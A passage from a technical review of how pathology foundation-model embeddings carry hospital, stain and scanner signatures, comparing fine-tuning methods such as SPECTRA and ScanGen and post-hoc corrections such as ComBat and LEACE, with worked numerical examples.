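| PathoROB index, Camelyon | 0.785 | 0.799 | 0.940 |
| PathoROB index, TCGA | 0.826 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| PathoROB index, Tolkach ESCA | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.964 |
| PLISM score | 41.1 | 46.4 | 64.5 |

On Camelyon, the share of informative neighbours that match by hospital fell from 21.5% with Atlas to 6% with Atlas 2. Familiarity with the test hospitals is unlikely to explain the drop, because none of the three institutions that supplied Atlas 2's slides contributed to Camelyon. The PLISM score, which compares images of the same tissue and needs no hospital labels, also supports the result.

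Alber and colleagues changed the amount of data, the model's size and the training method together, so the gain over Atlas can't be attributed to scale. Some of them also developed PathoROB, so an independent evaluation would carry more weight. They also trained two small encoders, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, to imitate Atlas 2, and report that both are more robust than the competing models. H0-mini, an 86-million-parameter encoder that imitates H-optimus-0, has a higher Camelyon index than the original, 0.741 compared with 0.659. A robust encoder therefore doesn't have to be large, although each of these small ones learned from a large one.

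### A weaker signature or a stronger competitor

A higher index can mean that the hospital signal has shrunk or that the tissue signal has grown. Kömen and colleagues noticed this difference in their 2024 study of nine encoders. Newer models generally made the hospital easier to identify, yet UNI and Virchow were more robust than older models in the shortcut test with partial imbalance. The k-NN and nearest-average probes also recovered less hospital information from Virchow than from UNI, Prov-GigaPath or Phikon. The signature was present in all of them, but it influenced embedding distances less in Virchow.

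An extension of the earlier two-number example shows why a dominance score cannot separate the two explanations. Let the tissue number be +b for tumour and −b for normal tissue. Let the hospital number average +c for hospital A and −c for hospital B, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each hospital. The margin, measured between group averages, is (b − c)/(b + c).

| | b | c | Margin | Linear probe for the hospital | Gap between hospitals, in standard deviations |
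|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 1 | 1.5 | −0.20 | 99.9% | 6 |
| Tissue signal tripled | 3 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 99.9% | 6 |
| Hospital signal cut to a third | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 84% | 2 |

Both changes produce the same margin, but only the second removes information about the hospital. A linear probe shows the difference here, but it would not if the hospital signal started out much stronger, because halving a gap of 12 standard deviations to 6 leaves the probe's accuracy almost perfect. The size of the gap, measured on patients the probe has not seen, would show a partial reduction because, unlike accuracy, it has no upper limit.

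On Camelyon, newer encoders appear to have strengthened the tissue signal without removing the hospital signal. Zhang and colleagues' linear probes still identified the hospital almost perfectly from newer encoders such as Virchow2, UNI2-h and H-optimus-1. In BIFOLD's two-dimensional plots of Camelyon embeddings, Phikon-v2's tiles split first by hospital, while Virchow2's split first into tumour and normal tissue and then by hospital within each group. A developer who coloured the Virchow2 plot only by diagnosis could easily miss the hospital split. The hospital signal may have weakened somewhat, but near-perfect probe accuracy would not show it.

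Whether the hospital signal has shrunk or the tissue signal has grown matters most when a developer moves to a harder task. In the first case, the benefit should carry over to any diagnosis. In the second, the encoder separates tumour from normal tissue more sharply, but its embeddings may still differ more between hospitals than between two grades of one cancer, or between tumours with and without a mutation. PRISM's median margin was positive for detecting prostate cancer but negative for grading it, which is consistent with the second case, although the two datasets also differed in other ways. A high index on Camelyon is therefore weak evidence that an encoder will be robust to hospital shortcuts when used to predict a mutation. Testing that requires repeating the shortcut experiment with the mutation as the label.

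## Training encoders to ignore stain and scanner

Larger encoders trained on more slides have mostly kept the hospital signature, probably because the usual training loss doesn't penalise it. To change this, developers can recolour the images during pretraining so that stain becomes a less reliable clue. They can also briefly fine-tune the finished encoder on slides each scanned by several machines, using a loss that favours similar embeddings for all scans of the same tissue.

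### Recolouring images during pretraining

The DINO loss favours features that two crops of one image have in common. If the software recolours each crop separately and at random, the crops have less colour in common. Suppose a crop's hue is the slide's own hue plus a random change. The correlation between the hues of two crops from one slide is then

ρ = σ²_slide / (σ²_slide + σ²_change),

where σ_slide is the standard deviation of hue between slides and σ_change is that of the random changes. Without random changes, ρ is 1. It falls to 0.5 when the changes vary as much as the slides do, and to 0.1 when their standard deviation is three times as large. Recording the hue then does little to reduce the loss. But both crops still have the same section thickness and the same compression, so those parts of the signature remain as useful as before.

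Developers can recolour images in two ways. Ordinary colour distortion, which comes from work on photographs, changes hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, and can turn tissue green. Stain augmentation stays closer to the colours laboratories produce. In its most common form, described in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (Hua and Zhou, 2026), the software separates the dyes, much as Macenko's method does, and then randomly scales and shifts the amount of each.

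Early ablations provide little evidence about robustness. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised Learning on Diverse Pathology Datasets* (2022) found that stain augmentation clashed with ordinary colour distortion, because both alter colour statistics, and that randomly converting images to grey worked surprisingly well. *Efficient Self-Supervised Barlow Twins from Limited Tissue Slide Cohorts* (2024) found no benefit from RandStainNA, which recolours images in realistic stain styles, but its training and test images had the same stain, so there was no stain difference to overcome.

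Hua and Zhou tested the idea on unfamiliar stains, though they trained classifiers, not a foundation model. Their method gives a network two differently stained versions of each oral tissue image and penalises it when the embeddings or predictions differ. They simulated five hospitals by recolouring one public collection. With frozen features from a pathology foundation model, the method raised the AUROC on these simulated hospitals from 92.3 to 93.4%. On a real, independent group of 150 patients, every method they tried did no better than chance. Hua and Zhou attribute this failure to a different field of view, which recolouring cannot imitate. To address that kind of difference, *DaX* was trained on crops at continuously varying magnifications, from 2.5× to 20×.

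### Virchow2, GenBio-PathFM and H0-mini

Virchow2's developers adapted the standard distortions to tissue. According to *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* (Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues, 2025), the developers avoided large changes in aspect ratio, which can distort the shape of cells. They also left out solarization, which inverts the brightest pixels and produces colours that no stain would. Both choices protect the appearance of the tissue more than they hide the stain. Virchow2 is slightly more robust than Virchow, but it's unclear how much the distortions contributed, because the training slides also changed.

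GenBio-PathFM's developers trained it with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv compared ten encoders before and after further training. Before that training, GenBio-PathFM had the highest PathoROB index, averaging 0.886 over three datasets. The encoders differ in data and design as well as training loss, so this result does not establish that DINOv3 caused the higher score.

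Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large trained network, the teacher. H0-mini was distilled from H-optimus-0. It did better than its teacher on Camelyon, but Filiot and colleagues measured almost identical averages over all three PathoROB datasets, 0.814 for H0-mini and 0.811 for H-optimus-0. Distillation therefore produced a much smaller encoder without clearly changing robustness, as expected if a student copies everything in its teacher's outputs, including information about the hospital.

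### An adapter trained with strong recolouring

Pretraining a large encoder again just to test one distortion would be expensive. Bøe and colleagues instead adapted two finished encoders, Phikon and Virchow2, with a variant of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). An encoder consists largely of matrices of weights. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + AB

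Training changes only A and B. If W has 1,536 rows and 1,536 columns, it contains about 2.4 million weights. With an adapter of rank 32, A has 32 columns and B has 32 rows, and together they contain 98,304 weights, 4.2% as many as W. Bøe and colleagues used DoRA with a rank of 16. DoRA also adjusts the overall size of the weights separately from their direction.

They trained the adapters with the DINO loss and strong distortions, including hue shifts across the full range, large changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, and blur. The images came from 1,020 slides of squamous cell lung cancer: 498 from TCGA, 289 from the University Hospital of North Norway and 233 from Mainz in Germany. One laboratory scanned the Norwegian and German slides, but each hospital had stained its own. They trained a separate adapter on each dataset, then divided tiles from all three datasets into 200 clusters.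 The table gives the average share of a cluster's tiles that came from the cluster's most common dataset.

| | Phikon | Virchow2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Adapter trained on TCGA | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Adapter trained on Norwegian slides | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Adapter trained on German slides | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Bøe and colleagues give one-third as the best possible value, but that is true only if the datasets are the same size. TCGA supplied 49% of the slides, and the team took the same number of tiles from each slide, so completely mixed clusters would score about 0.49. Virchow2 came very close to 0.49 after training on the Norwegian slides. The adapters also removed most of the separation by dataset in Phikon's clusters, which had been almost complete.

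Well-mixed clusters do not guarantee useful embeddings, because an encoder that captured less of everything would also mix the datasets. The team looked at the clusters and found that they still grouped similar tissue, but did not measure this. Survival predictions from the original encoders had been worse on outside data, and the team did not repeat that test with the adapters. In a brief trial with weaker distortions, a plot of Phikon's embeddings showed less mixing. This suggests that the strength of the recolouring mattered, although the team gives no figures.

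### ScanGen

Artificial distortions imitate only the differences that a developer thinks of. Rescanned slides contain the real differences between scanners, and each scan comes with a known match. Carloni and colleagues used such matches to train ScanGen, which adds a small projection network between a frozen encoder and the classifier. For two specimens, m and n, the ScanGen loss is

L = (1 − α) · d(m₁, m₂)² + α · max(0, r − d(m₁, n₁))²,

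where the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for two scanners and d is the cosine distance between projected embeddings. The first term pulls the two scans of specimen m together. The second pushes two specimens on the same scanner apart until they are at least r from each other. Without it, the network could satisfy the first term by giving every image the same embedding. The team used an r of about 1 and an α between 0.12 and 0.21, and trained the network to predict EGFR mutations at the same time.

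The ScanGen component was trained on 54 specimens and tested on 224 others from the same six scanners. The coefficient of variation between scanners fell for all five encoders, from 0.39 to 0.12 for Phikon but only from 0.45 to 0.41 for Prov-GigaPath. AUROC rose by 0.01 to 0.03, a small gain for a test set of this size.

The coefficient divides by the mean output, so adding the same amount to every output can lower the coefficient without making the scanners agree better or changing the AUROC. Part of the improvement could therefore come from a general shift in the outputs.

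Training on three scanner models improved agreement across all six by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five. The worst combinations most often included both Leica Aperio scanners, probably because two similar machines provide little variety. Carloni and colleagues built the correction into one diagnostic tool, so a developer would have to train it again for every new task. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* also adds its robustness losses when training the diagnostic tool. Changing the encoder itself would make the correction available to every tool built on it.

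### How SPECTRA arranges its batches

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* presents SPECTRA, a method that keeps the encoder's original weights fixed and trains rank-32 LoRA adapters, which add 2.7 to 4.4% to the number of parameters. Training requires no diagnoses. It uses images from PLISM, a set of 91 slides aligned by software so that each of 16,278 locations has a matching tile on every slide.

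A stain and a scanner together form an acquisition condition. SPECTRA's developers trained on ten stains and five scanners, which make 50 conditions, and reserved the other three stains and two scanners for testing. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose two conditions and 900 locations at random, which gives 1,800 tiles.
2. Take the tile at one location under the first condition as the query.
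3. Compare its embedding with those of all 900 tiles under the second condition. One shows the same location and is the correct match. The other 899 are wrong.
4. Adjust the adapters to raise the similarity of the correct match relative to the others.
5. Do the same for every location, and in the other direction between the two conditions.

The loss for a query at location i is InfoNCE, the cross-entropy of picking the right tile:

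Lᵢ = −ln [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the query and the candidate at location j, and j runs over all candidates. The temperature τ is set low, at 0.07, so that small differences in similarity have a large effect.

In ordinary contrastive training, an encoder has to match a query to another crop of the same image, and most of the wrong candidates come from other slides. The correct crop has the query's stain and scanner but many wrong candidates don't, so the encoder can find the match partly by recognising the scanner. When all the candidates have the same stain and scanner, the encoder can't use either to tell which candidate is correct.

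An invented example with three candidates shows the difference. Suppose that, based on the tissue alone, the query has a similarity of 0.60 with the correct match, 0.56 with a tile of the same tissue type and 0.46 with a tile of another type. A difference in scanner, we also suppose, lowers any similarity by 0.20.

| | Correct match | Same tissue type | Other tissue type | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
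| Scanner has no effect | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Only the match shares the query's scanner | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| All candidates come from another scanner | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| As above, with tissue better separated | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

In the first row, dividing the similarities by 0.07 and taking exponentials gives the wrong candidates 0.565 and 0.135 times the weight of the match. The loss is ln(1 + 0.565 + 0.135), or 0.53. In the second row, the scanner signature cuts the loss to 0.04, although the encoder describes the tissue no better. The third row shows SPECTRA's arrangement, where the signature lowers all three similarities equally, so the loss stays at 0.53 and the encoder can reduce it only by separating the tissue better.

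As the third row shows, a uniform drop in similarity leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not directly penalise a scanner offset that is the same for every tile. It penalises the offset indirectly because the embeddings have a fixed length. If the offset accounts for half of an embedding's squared length, the tissue differences between candidates are only half as large as they could be. This indirect penalty weakens once the encoder can easily pick out the match.

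SPECTRA calculates the loss twice, once from the encoder's summary of the tile and once from a weighted average of its descriptions of small areas within the tile. The first calculation multiplies the weight of candidates of the query's own tissue type by about 20, so in the example the loss rises from 0.53 to 2.52 and the encoder must distinguish finer differences. The second leaves those candidates out, and the loss falls to 0.13. This refinement seems unnecessary. Of the five encoders the developers tested it on, only Phikon-v2's PathoROB index improved by more than their margin for noise, and by just 0.009. The refinement also lowered scores in 14 of 15 comparisons on other classification tasks.

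### Results on seven encoders

The developers trained each encoder three times. The table gives the PathoROB index, averaged over three datasets, and scores on two tests of general usefulness. The HEST score is the correlation between gene expression predicted from the embeddings and measured gene expression, averaged over nine tasks. The CPTAC score is the average AUROC on 38 slide-classification tasks, most of which predict mutations or immune classes.

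| Encoder | PathoROB index | HEST correlation | CPTAC AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 → 0.836 | 0.375 → 0.391 | 0.649 → 0.687 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 → 0.888 | 0.383 → 0.395 | 0.660 → 0.678 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.907 | 0.414 → 0.424 | 0.675 → 0.698 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.908 | 0.395 → 0.412 | 0.664 → 0.690 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 → 0.906 | 0.415 → 0.423 | 0.673 → 0.690 |
| Virchow | 0.815 → 0.890 | 0.406 → 0.408 | 0.661 → 0.684 |
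| Virchow2 | 0.861 → 0.909 | 0.403 → 0.409 | 0.679 → 0.688 |

The index rose most on Camelyon, where Virchow2's went from 0.806 to 0.916, compared with 0.822 to 0.841 on the TCGA dataset. This fits the earlier evidence that much of the Camelyon signature comes from the scanners. PLISM's slides all come from one tissue microarray, so training on them does little or nothing to teach an encoder to ignore differences in fixation, which may be a larger part of the signature in TCGA.

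The developers used the PathoROB index to decide when to stop training, so they caution that its gains are biased upwards. The bias is probably small for the encoders that improved most. In a separate experiment with larger batches, Phikon-v2 had an index of 0.824 at step 750, which the team had not selected for its score, compared with 0.836 at the selected steps. A small bias matters more for Virchow2, which gained only 0.048. For all 21 training runs, the team selected steps between 100 and 200, by which point training had used at most 360,000 tiles, less than half of the training tiles.

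SPECTRA also raised every encoder's score on the PLISM retrieval test, to over 99% across scanners and 88 to 93% across stains. Every pair in this test included a stain or scanner that was not used in training, but this was not always the condition being compared. The list of reserved conditions implies that 30 of the 73 scanner comparisons were between two training scanners, with an unfamiliar stain on both slides. The test also used the same tissue locations as training. It therefore shows that the adapters work on new combinations of stain and scanner, but provides weaker evidence about new scanners and none about new tissue.

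The HEST and CPTAC results are more independent, because the developers used neither to select the encoders. Average scores rose for all seven, although Virchow's gain on HEST was within the variation between runs. Of the 63 HEST results, 42 improved and 21 got worse.

Results were less uniform on THUNDER, a collection of tests on individual tiles. Segmentation (outlining structures) changed by no more than the variation between repeated tests. Calibration worsened on average for four of the seven encoders, and the change exceeded the variation between training runs for Midnight-12k, Virchow2 and UNI2-h. Much of the worsening came from BRACS, a breast dataset with 570 test images. With BRACS excluded, calibration worsened only for Midnight-12k and UNI2-h. Better classification did not guarantee better calibration, so it is worth checking calibration again when adopting one of these encoders.

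### Waiv's ten fine-tuned encoders

Filiot and colleagues at Waiv reported similar gains two months before SPECTRA's evaluation of their work. Their fine-tuning raised the average PathoROB index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. Five of the ten also appear in SPECTRA's results.

| Encoder | Before, as Waiv measured it | After SPECTRA | After Waiv's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.836 | 0.806 |
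| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.811 | 0.906 | 0.917 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.909 | 0.918 |

The agreement between the two results makes it less likely that either depends on a quirk of one training procedure. The gains varied in size. GenBio-PathFM, already the most robust, rose from 0.886 to 0.918. The original Phikon rose from 0.011 to only 0.244 on Camelyon, so the hospital signature still dominated its embeddings on that dataset.

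The most visible change was in Phikon-v2's embeddings on Camelyon, which had clustered largely by scanner before fine-tuning. Afterward, the clusters' agreement with hospital labels, measured by the adjusted Rand index, fell from 0.46 to 0.01, while their agreement with tissue labels rose from 0.00 to 0.67. According to Filiot and colleagues, none of the five hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning.

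They also tested H-optimus-0 on SCORPION, with candidates that included neighbouring tiles and tiles from the query's own scanner. This test is harder than PLISM retrieval, where a shared scanner cannot cause wrong matches. Fine-tuning raised the mean average precision, which is 1 when the correct matches always rank first, from 0.91 to 0.99. The fine-tuned encoder also reached a given accuracy about eight layers earlier than the original. The team infers that correcting only the final embeddings could not remove the whole scanner effect, but they did not test such a correction in this experiment.

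General performance mostly improved too. The average HEST correlation rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100. Calibration improved for five encoders, including UNI2-h, and worsened for the other five. UNI2-h's calibration had worsened under SPECTRA, so making an encoder more robust does not necessarily worsen its calibration. Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off, which is true of the averages, but some encoders did worse on some tasks. For example, H0-mini did slightly worse overall on THUNDER, and Phikon's average on survival tasks fell from 55.0 to 53.6.

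The main weakness of this evidence is that outsiders cannot repeat Waiv's work. According to SPECTRA's developers, as of September 2026 Waiv's preprint did not disclose the loss, the training data, how the team paired the images or which weights it changed. Waiv has released two of the ten encoders, the fine-tuned versions of Phikon-v2 and Midnight-12k, which other groups can test. SPECTRA's training code is public, but the project too has a commercial connection, since its contact address is at Sophont, which also developed OpenMidnight.

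### Whether the hospital is still decodable

Both groups mainly measured whether tissue or acquisition influences the embeddings more. Neither group's main results include a linear probe for the hospital or scanner after fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the signature is gone or only smaller.

There is reason to expect that some of the scanner signature survives training. Suppose it accounts for 4% of an embedding's squared length and points in opposite directions for two scanners. Every similarity between embeddings from different scanners is then 0.08 lower than it would be within one scanner. Such a uniform drop affects neither SPECTRA's loss nor PLISM retrieval, but a linear probe could identify the scanner every time if the tissue varied little in that direction.

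SPECTRA also calculates its loss after passing each embedding through a small extra network, which the developers discard after training. That network could remove part of the scanner signature from its own output while the signature remains in the embedding that a diagnostic tool receives. The high PathoROB indices don't rule out a remaining signature that matters when predicting labels with a fainter effect on the tissue, such as a mutation.

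Repeating the shortcut experiment with an encoder before and after fine-tuning would directly test whether fine-tuning reduces the loss of accuracy. If most of the loss disappeared, any stain or scanner signature that a probe could still detect would be much less worrying.

### Whether useful information was lost

An encoder could also become more robust by ignoring tissue features that happen to vary with stain. The clearest sign of this risk is the drop in scores on TCGA-uniform, a THUNDER test with 32 classes drawn from TCGA. After SPECTRA, both k-NN and linear-probe scores fell for all seven encoders, with k-NN scores falling by 6.6 percentage points on average. Phikon-v2's k-NN score fell the most, from 69.1 to 58.2.

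A fall in scores on TCGA may mean that the encoders had previously used hospital signatures to recognise cancer types, since many TCGA institutions supplied only one type. In that case, the earlier scores were too high and the fall is an improvement. But the encoders may also have lost information about the tissue, and SPECTRA's developers say that their experiments cannot distinguish the two explanations. Preserved-site cross-validation, in which no hospital appears in both training and test data, could help. If the fine-tuned encoder matched the original under that split, the fall under the ordinary split would suggest that it had stopped relying on hospital signatures.

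The CPTAC results are similarly ambiguous. The AUROC for the grade of squamous cell lung cancer fell for all seven encoders, by 0.02 to 0.09, and the AUROC for EGFR mutations in lung adenocarcinoma fell for six. Immune class in lung adenocarcinoma, by contrast, became easier to predict with every encoder. Grading depends partly on the shape of individual nuclei, and training with SPECTRA may make encoders disregard some of that detail. PLISM slides with different stains are neighbouring slices that contain different cells, yet the loss treats them as showing the same thing. The developers recognise this risk in general terms. Hospitals can also differ in how they grade tumours, so a weaker hospital signature might lower the same scores. Pairing only scans of the same physical slide would avoid the mismatch between cells, but would train encoders to ignore only the scanner.

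## Correcting embeddings after they are computed

Fine-tuning requires access to an encoder's weights, and a laboratory that adopts the fine-tuned encoder must recompute all its stored embeddings. Adjusting the existing embeddings instead, which researchers call harmonization, avoids both requirements. A developer can estimate each hospital's effect and subtract it, delete the directions that separate the hospitals, or train a small network to make the hospitals harder to tell apart. New tools appear regularly. Nguyen and Ho (2026) propose one in *fmMAP* after finding that embeddings clustered by medical centre, and the University of Chicago's *Embedding-Space Harmonization for Robust Foundation Model Deployment* presents another, FEATMAP.

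### ComBat

Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published ComBat in 2007 for microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once and whose readings vary between batches. According to *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology*, ComBat and related methods are designed for tables of numbers, which limits their direct use on slides. Embeddings avoid this problem because they form such a table, with one row per tile or slide and one column for each number in the embedding.

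ComBat assumes that each hospital shifts and stretches every number. For number g of sample j from hospital i, the model is

y = α_g + x_j β_g + σ_g (γ_ig + δ_ig ε).

Here α_g is the number's overall average, σ_g is its typical spread, and ε is random variation with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The hospital's shift is γ_ig and its stretch is δ_ig. Known facts about the patient, such as the diagnosis, are in x_j, and β_g is their effect. A developer can leave out both x_j and β_g.

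1. Estimate α, β and σ with a regression that also includes the hospital, and standardise every value: z = (y − α_g − x_j β_g)/σ_g.
2. For each hospital and each number, compute the mean of the z values, γ̂_ig, and their variance.
3. Shrink these estimates. ComBat assumes that a hospital's shifts in the different numbers scatter around a common average γ̄_i with variance τ_i². With n_i samples from the hospital, the shrunken shift is

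γ*_ig = (n_i τ_i² γ̂_ig + δ*²_ig γ̄_i) / (n_i τ_i² + δ*²_ig).

The shrunken variance is δ*²_ig = [θ_i + ½ Σ_j (z − γ*_ig)²] / (n_i/2 + λ_i − 1), where θ_i and λ_i describe how the variances scatter across the embedding's numbers. The formulas for γ*_ig and δ*²_ig depend on each other, so the software alternates between them until both values converge.

4. Correct every value: y* = σ_g (z − γ*_ig)/δ*_ig + α_g + x_j β_g.

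Suppose a hospital's raw shift in one number in the embedding is 0.8, its average shift over all the numbers is 0.2, τ² is 0.09 and δ* is 1.2. The shrunken shift is 0.43 with 10 samples and 0.76 with 200, because ComBat gives more weight to the raw estimate when there are more samples. If α is 5 and σ is 2, ComBat corrects a value of 8 to 6.8 with 10 samples and to 6.2 with 200.

Shrinkage helps in microarray studies with a few samples per batch, but it has almost no effect on tile embeddings. With 50,000 tiles per hospital, as in Kömen and colleagues' probe experiments, the raw estimate in this example would get over 99.9% of the weight. ComBat then amounts to centring and rescaling each hospital's embeddings. The formula also treats every tile as independent, even if all the tiles come from a few dozen slides.

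### When the correction removes biology

ComBat can remove a difference between patients as if it were a difference between laboratories. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue, and two hospitals prepare their slides identically. Hospital A supplies 90 tumour tiles and 10 normal ones, and hospital B supplies 10 tumour tiles and 90 normal ones. The hospitals' averages are 0.9 and 0.1, and centring subtracts each average from that hospital's tiles.

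| | Tiles | Before | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, tumour | 90 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hospital A, normal | 10 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Hospital B, tumour | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hospital B, normal | 90 | 0 | −0.1 |

A cut-off at 0 still separates the tissues, but centring has shrunk the gap between the two large groups from 1 to 0.2. If the values also vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.25, the best single cut-off classifies 98% of tiles correctly before centring and 69% afterwards. ComBat's rescaling doesn't help, because both hospitals' values have the same spread.

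Centring preserves the differences within each hospital, so separate cut-offs of −0.4 for A and 0.4 for B would restore the 98%. But the correction was meant to let one classifier serve all the hospitals.

### Why including the diagnosis does not solve this for new patients

The usual remedy is to include the diagnosis as a covariate, the x in ComBat's model. The regression then compares the hospitals within each tissue type. In the example, it estimates a tissue effect of 1 and no difference between the hospitals, so ComBat correctly leaves the embeddings unchanged. This estimate depends on the 10 normal tiles from A and the 10 tumour tiles from B. Under complete confounding, those tiles would be absent, and the data could not show whether the tissue or the hospital caused the difference in the embeddings.

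Developers know the diagnoses in their training data, but the tool has to predict a new patient's diagnosis. If the patient comes from a hospital in the training data, the developer can subtract the stored shift without knowing the diagnosis, but needs the diagnosis to undo the stretch. For example, with a stretch of 2 and a tissue effect of 1, ComBat's formula gives the same raw value a result 0.5 higher if the developer enters "tumour" instead of "normal". Harmonizing a test set using its diagnoses therefore gives the classifier information about the labels it is supposed to predict.

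A new hospital is harder to correct for because its shift is unknown. If its first 100 patients average 0.7 on an embedding feature and the training average was 0.5, the cause could be a different stain or a larger share of tumours. Diagnoses for those patients would help to separate the two, but the hospital would need to collect them before using the tool. ComBat also preserves only the biological differences that its covariates describe, so if the hospitals' tumours differ in grade or mutations as well, it can remove part of that difference.

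### Corrections in the PathoROB study

In the PathoROB study, Kömen and colleagues found that correcting the embeddings of trained encoders considerably reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate it. Ebbert and Della Corte report that performance in that study still dropped across medical centres even with both stain normalization and batch correction of the embeddings. BIFOLD emphasises that these techniques are practical because they don't require retraining the encoder.

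PathoROB's datasets contain the same mix of classes from every centre, so a correction fitted to the full datasets would avoid the mistake in the example above. Hospitals with different patients might benefit less.

### Re-standardising blood-cell embeddings

Over-correction occurs with real embeddings. In their blood-cell study, Sharma and Tapadiva tried a simple correction that needs no labels. They subtracted the new batch's average from each embedding and divided the result by the batch's spread. They tested this with 15 encoders on three new datasets, each with six mixes of the five cell types, for 18 combinations in all.

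The correction helped when the cell types were balanced or only mildly imbalanced. But with a realistic blood mix, which is mostly neutrophils, it lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 on average, and by 0.08 when the share of neutrophils was even higher.

Suppose a number in the embedding is 1 for neutrophils and 0 for the other four cell types. It averages 0.2 in a balanced training set and 0.7 in a batch with 70% neutrophils. The correction treats the difference of 0.5 as a scanner effect.

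Sharma and Tapadiva's remedy, Class-Balanced Re-standardization, uses predicted cell types in place of the missing labels:

1. Classify the new cells with the original classifier.
2. Average the embeddings of each predicted type separately, then average those averages, giving every type equal weight.
3. Subtract the result from every embedding and divide by the typical spread within a type.

In the invented example, the balanced average is 0.2 for both sets of cells if the predictions are correct, so the false scanner effect disappears. In the experiment, macro-F1 rose in all 18 combinations, by 0.059 on average, and most of the gain came from subtracting the balanced average. Two more elaborate methods lowered macro-F1 on average. One of them, BBSE, lowered it in all 18 combinations. BBSE adjusts predictions for the new mix of cell types but not for the scanner.

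This method partly avoids the problem with covariates, but it relies on predictions from the classifier it is meant to repair. If the classifier labels many lymphocytes as neutrophils, both averages will be wrong. The method achieved 61% of the gain that true labels would give, and it lowered the score in 29 of 270 combinations of encoder, dataset and mix. It reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy only from 0.35 to 0.29, so a laboratory would still need to recalibrate the probabilities.

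### Linear erasure

ComBat and re-standardisation require knowing which scanner or hospital a sample came from, whereas linear erasure applies one fixed formula to every embedding. Belrose and colleagues introduced one such method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), in 2023. It is based on the result that a linear classifier trained with a standard loss such as cross-entropy can do better than one that ignores the embedding if and only if the average embedding differs between hospitals.

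For two equally represented hospitals, let d be the difference between their average embeddings, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. LEACE replaces each embedding x with

x′ = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d].

The fraction measures how far x lies along the hospital difference d, giving more weight to directions in which the embeddings vary little. The formula removes that amount of d from x. If x − μ is replaced with d, the fraction becomes 1 and the result is d − d = 0, so the averages no longer differ. Among all linear corrections that meet the condition, LEACE moves the embeddings least in mean squared distance.

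With more hospitals, the procedure first rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions. It then removes every direction in which the hospitals' averages differ and undoes the rescaling. The number of directions removed is at most one less than the number of hospitals, so correcting for 34 medical centres would remove at most 33. Sharma and Tapadiva used a similar principle to remove three directions from blood-cell embeddings. Their datasets all had the same mix of cell types, which favours this kind of correction.

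LEACE does more damage than centring in the example with 90% and 10% tumours. The hospitals differ only in their share of tumours, so d points exactly from normal tissue to tumour, and LEACE removes that direction completely. No linear tumour detector could then do better than guessing. The same would happen with 51% and 49% tumours, because the formula depends on the direction of d, not its length. A real technical difference would usually turn d away from the tumour direction, and LEACE would then leave much more of the tissue signal.

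Nonlinear probes may still identify the hospital after erasure, because embeddings with equal averages can differ in other ways. Suppose two numbers in hospital A's embeddings are (1, 1) half the time and (−1, −1) the other half, while in hospital B's they are (1, −1) or (−1, 1) equally often. Both hospitals average (0, 0), and each number has the same spread in both, so neither LEACE nor ComBat changes anything. A k-NN probe would identify the hospital every time. The networks that combine a slide's tiles into a diagnosis are also nonlinear, so they could use such a pattern as a shortcut.

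### Adversarial adaptors

An adversarial method can, in principle, also remove nonlinear patterns. In *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, Zhang (2025), working separately from Zhang and colleagues, placed a small trainable network, called an adaptor, between the frozen encoder and two classifiers. One classifier uses the adaptor's output to predict the disease, and the other uses it to predict the hospital.

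The hospital classifier learns in the ordinary way. When its error signal passes back to the adaptor, a gradient reversal layer flips the sign, so the adaptor changes in whatever way makes the hospital harder to recognise. In effect, the adaptor minimises

L_disease − λ L_hospital,

where each L is a classifier's cross-entropy loss and λ sets how strongly the adaptor tries to hide the hospital. After training, the developer discards the hospital classifier and keeps the adaptor.

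Adversarial training can also remove biology. In the 90% and 10% example, a classifier that uses tissue information can identify the hospital 90% of the time, with a loss of 0.33. If the adaptor removed that information, the hospital classifier's loss would rise to 0.69, but the disease classifier's loss would also rise, from 0 to 0.69. Removing the information would lower the adaptor's total loss only if λ exceeded about 1.9. Zhang used a λ of 0.5, so the adaptor in this example would keep the information needed for the diagnosis. Training does not protect biology that the disease classifier doesn't need, so an adaptor trained for one diagnosis may discard information that another requires.

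Zhang took 20 breast cancer slides from each of the four largest contributors to TCGA. To limit differences between patients, the study included only White women aged 60 to 79. It used 4,029 tiles that CONCH had assigned with high confidence to their slide's diagnosis, ductal or lobular cancer. All tiles from a slide stayed in the same fold. The table gives results for five of the 11 encoders.
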